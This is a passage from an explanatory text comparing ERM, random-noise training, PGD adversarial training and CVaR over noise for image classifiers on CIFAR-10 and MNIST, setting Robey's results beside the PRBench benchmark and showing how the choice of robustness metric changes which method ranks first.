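Robey tested the method on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The comparison included PGD adversarial training, which uses repeated gradient steps to search for the most harmful change within the same limits. One measure was the share of test images for which a network classified at least 99% of noisy copies correctly.

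| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct in at least 99% of noisy copies | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| ERM with random noise | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| CVaR over noise | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

CVaR over noise was clearly the best at resisting random noise and reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, but it gave no protection against deliberate attacks. On MNIST the differences were smaller. The share of images with at least 99% of their noisy copies classified correctly was 98.5% with CVaR, 98.3% with adversarial training and 96.7% with ERM.

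Training on random noise did no better than plain ERM on CIFAR-10, which seems odd because it should help a network handle the same noise at test time. This baseline matters most for judging the effect of training on tail losses, because it uses the same noise as the tail-loss method and differs mainly in averaging the losses.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in a benchmark of 229 networks on seven datasets, and found that adversarial training generally made networks more resistant to random noise than CVaR did. Part of the disagreement with Robey comes from how resistance is measured. *PRBench* counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, on the grounds that the others have no robustness to measure, so lower clean accuracy doesn't reduce the score. Dividing Robey's figures by clean accuracy would also put adversarial training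 ahead, at about 98% to 94%.

Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' scores by clean accuracy brings that cost back. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the product in the fourth column:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Robust, among correctly classified images | Robust, among all images | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| ERM with random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
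| CVaR over noise | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |

"Robust" again means correct in at least 99% of noisy copies. Among all images, simple training on random noise, which averages over the noise, did best. CVaR, which concentrates on the tail of the noise, did worse than plain ERM and took 20 times as long as the simple training. It also took twice as long as adversarial training, although Robey describes it as requiring considerably less computation.

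CVaR reached 33% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with almost zero for training with random noise. This apparent advantage was not reliable protection, because CVaR's accuracy fell to zero under two other attacks. Its robustness to noise dropped by 3.9 percentage points between training and test images, compared with 11.4 for adversarial training.

The order changes when the noise is stronger than in training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks with noise of up to 0.12 of the brightness range, nearly four times the training limit. The adversarially trained network classified about 80% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 66% for training on random noise, 61% for CVaR and 45% for ERM. These figures count an image as an error if the network misclassified it without noise. The MNIST deletion tests couldn't reveal such a difference, because every method was adjusted to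 the share of pixels that would be missing.
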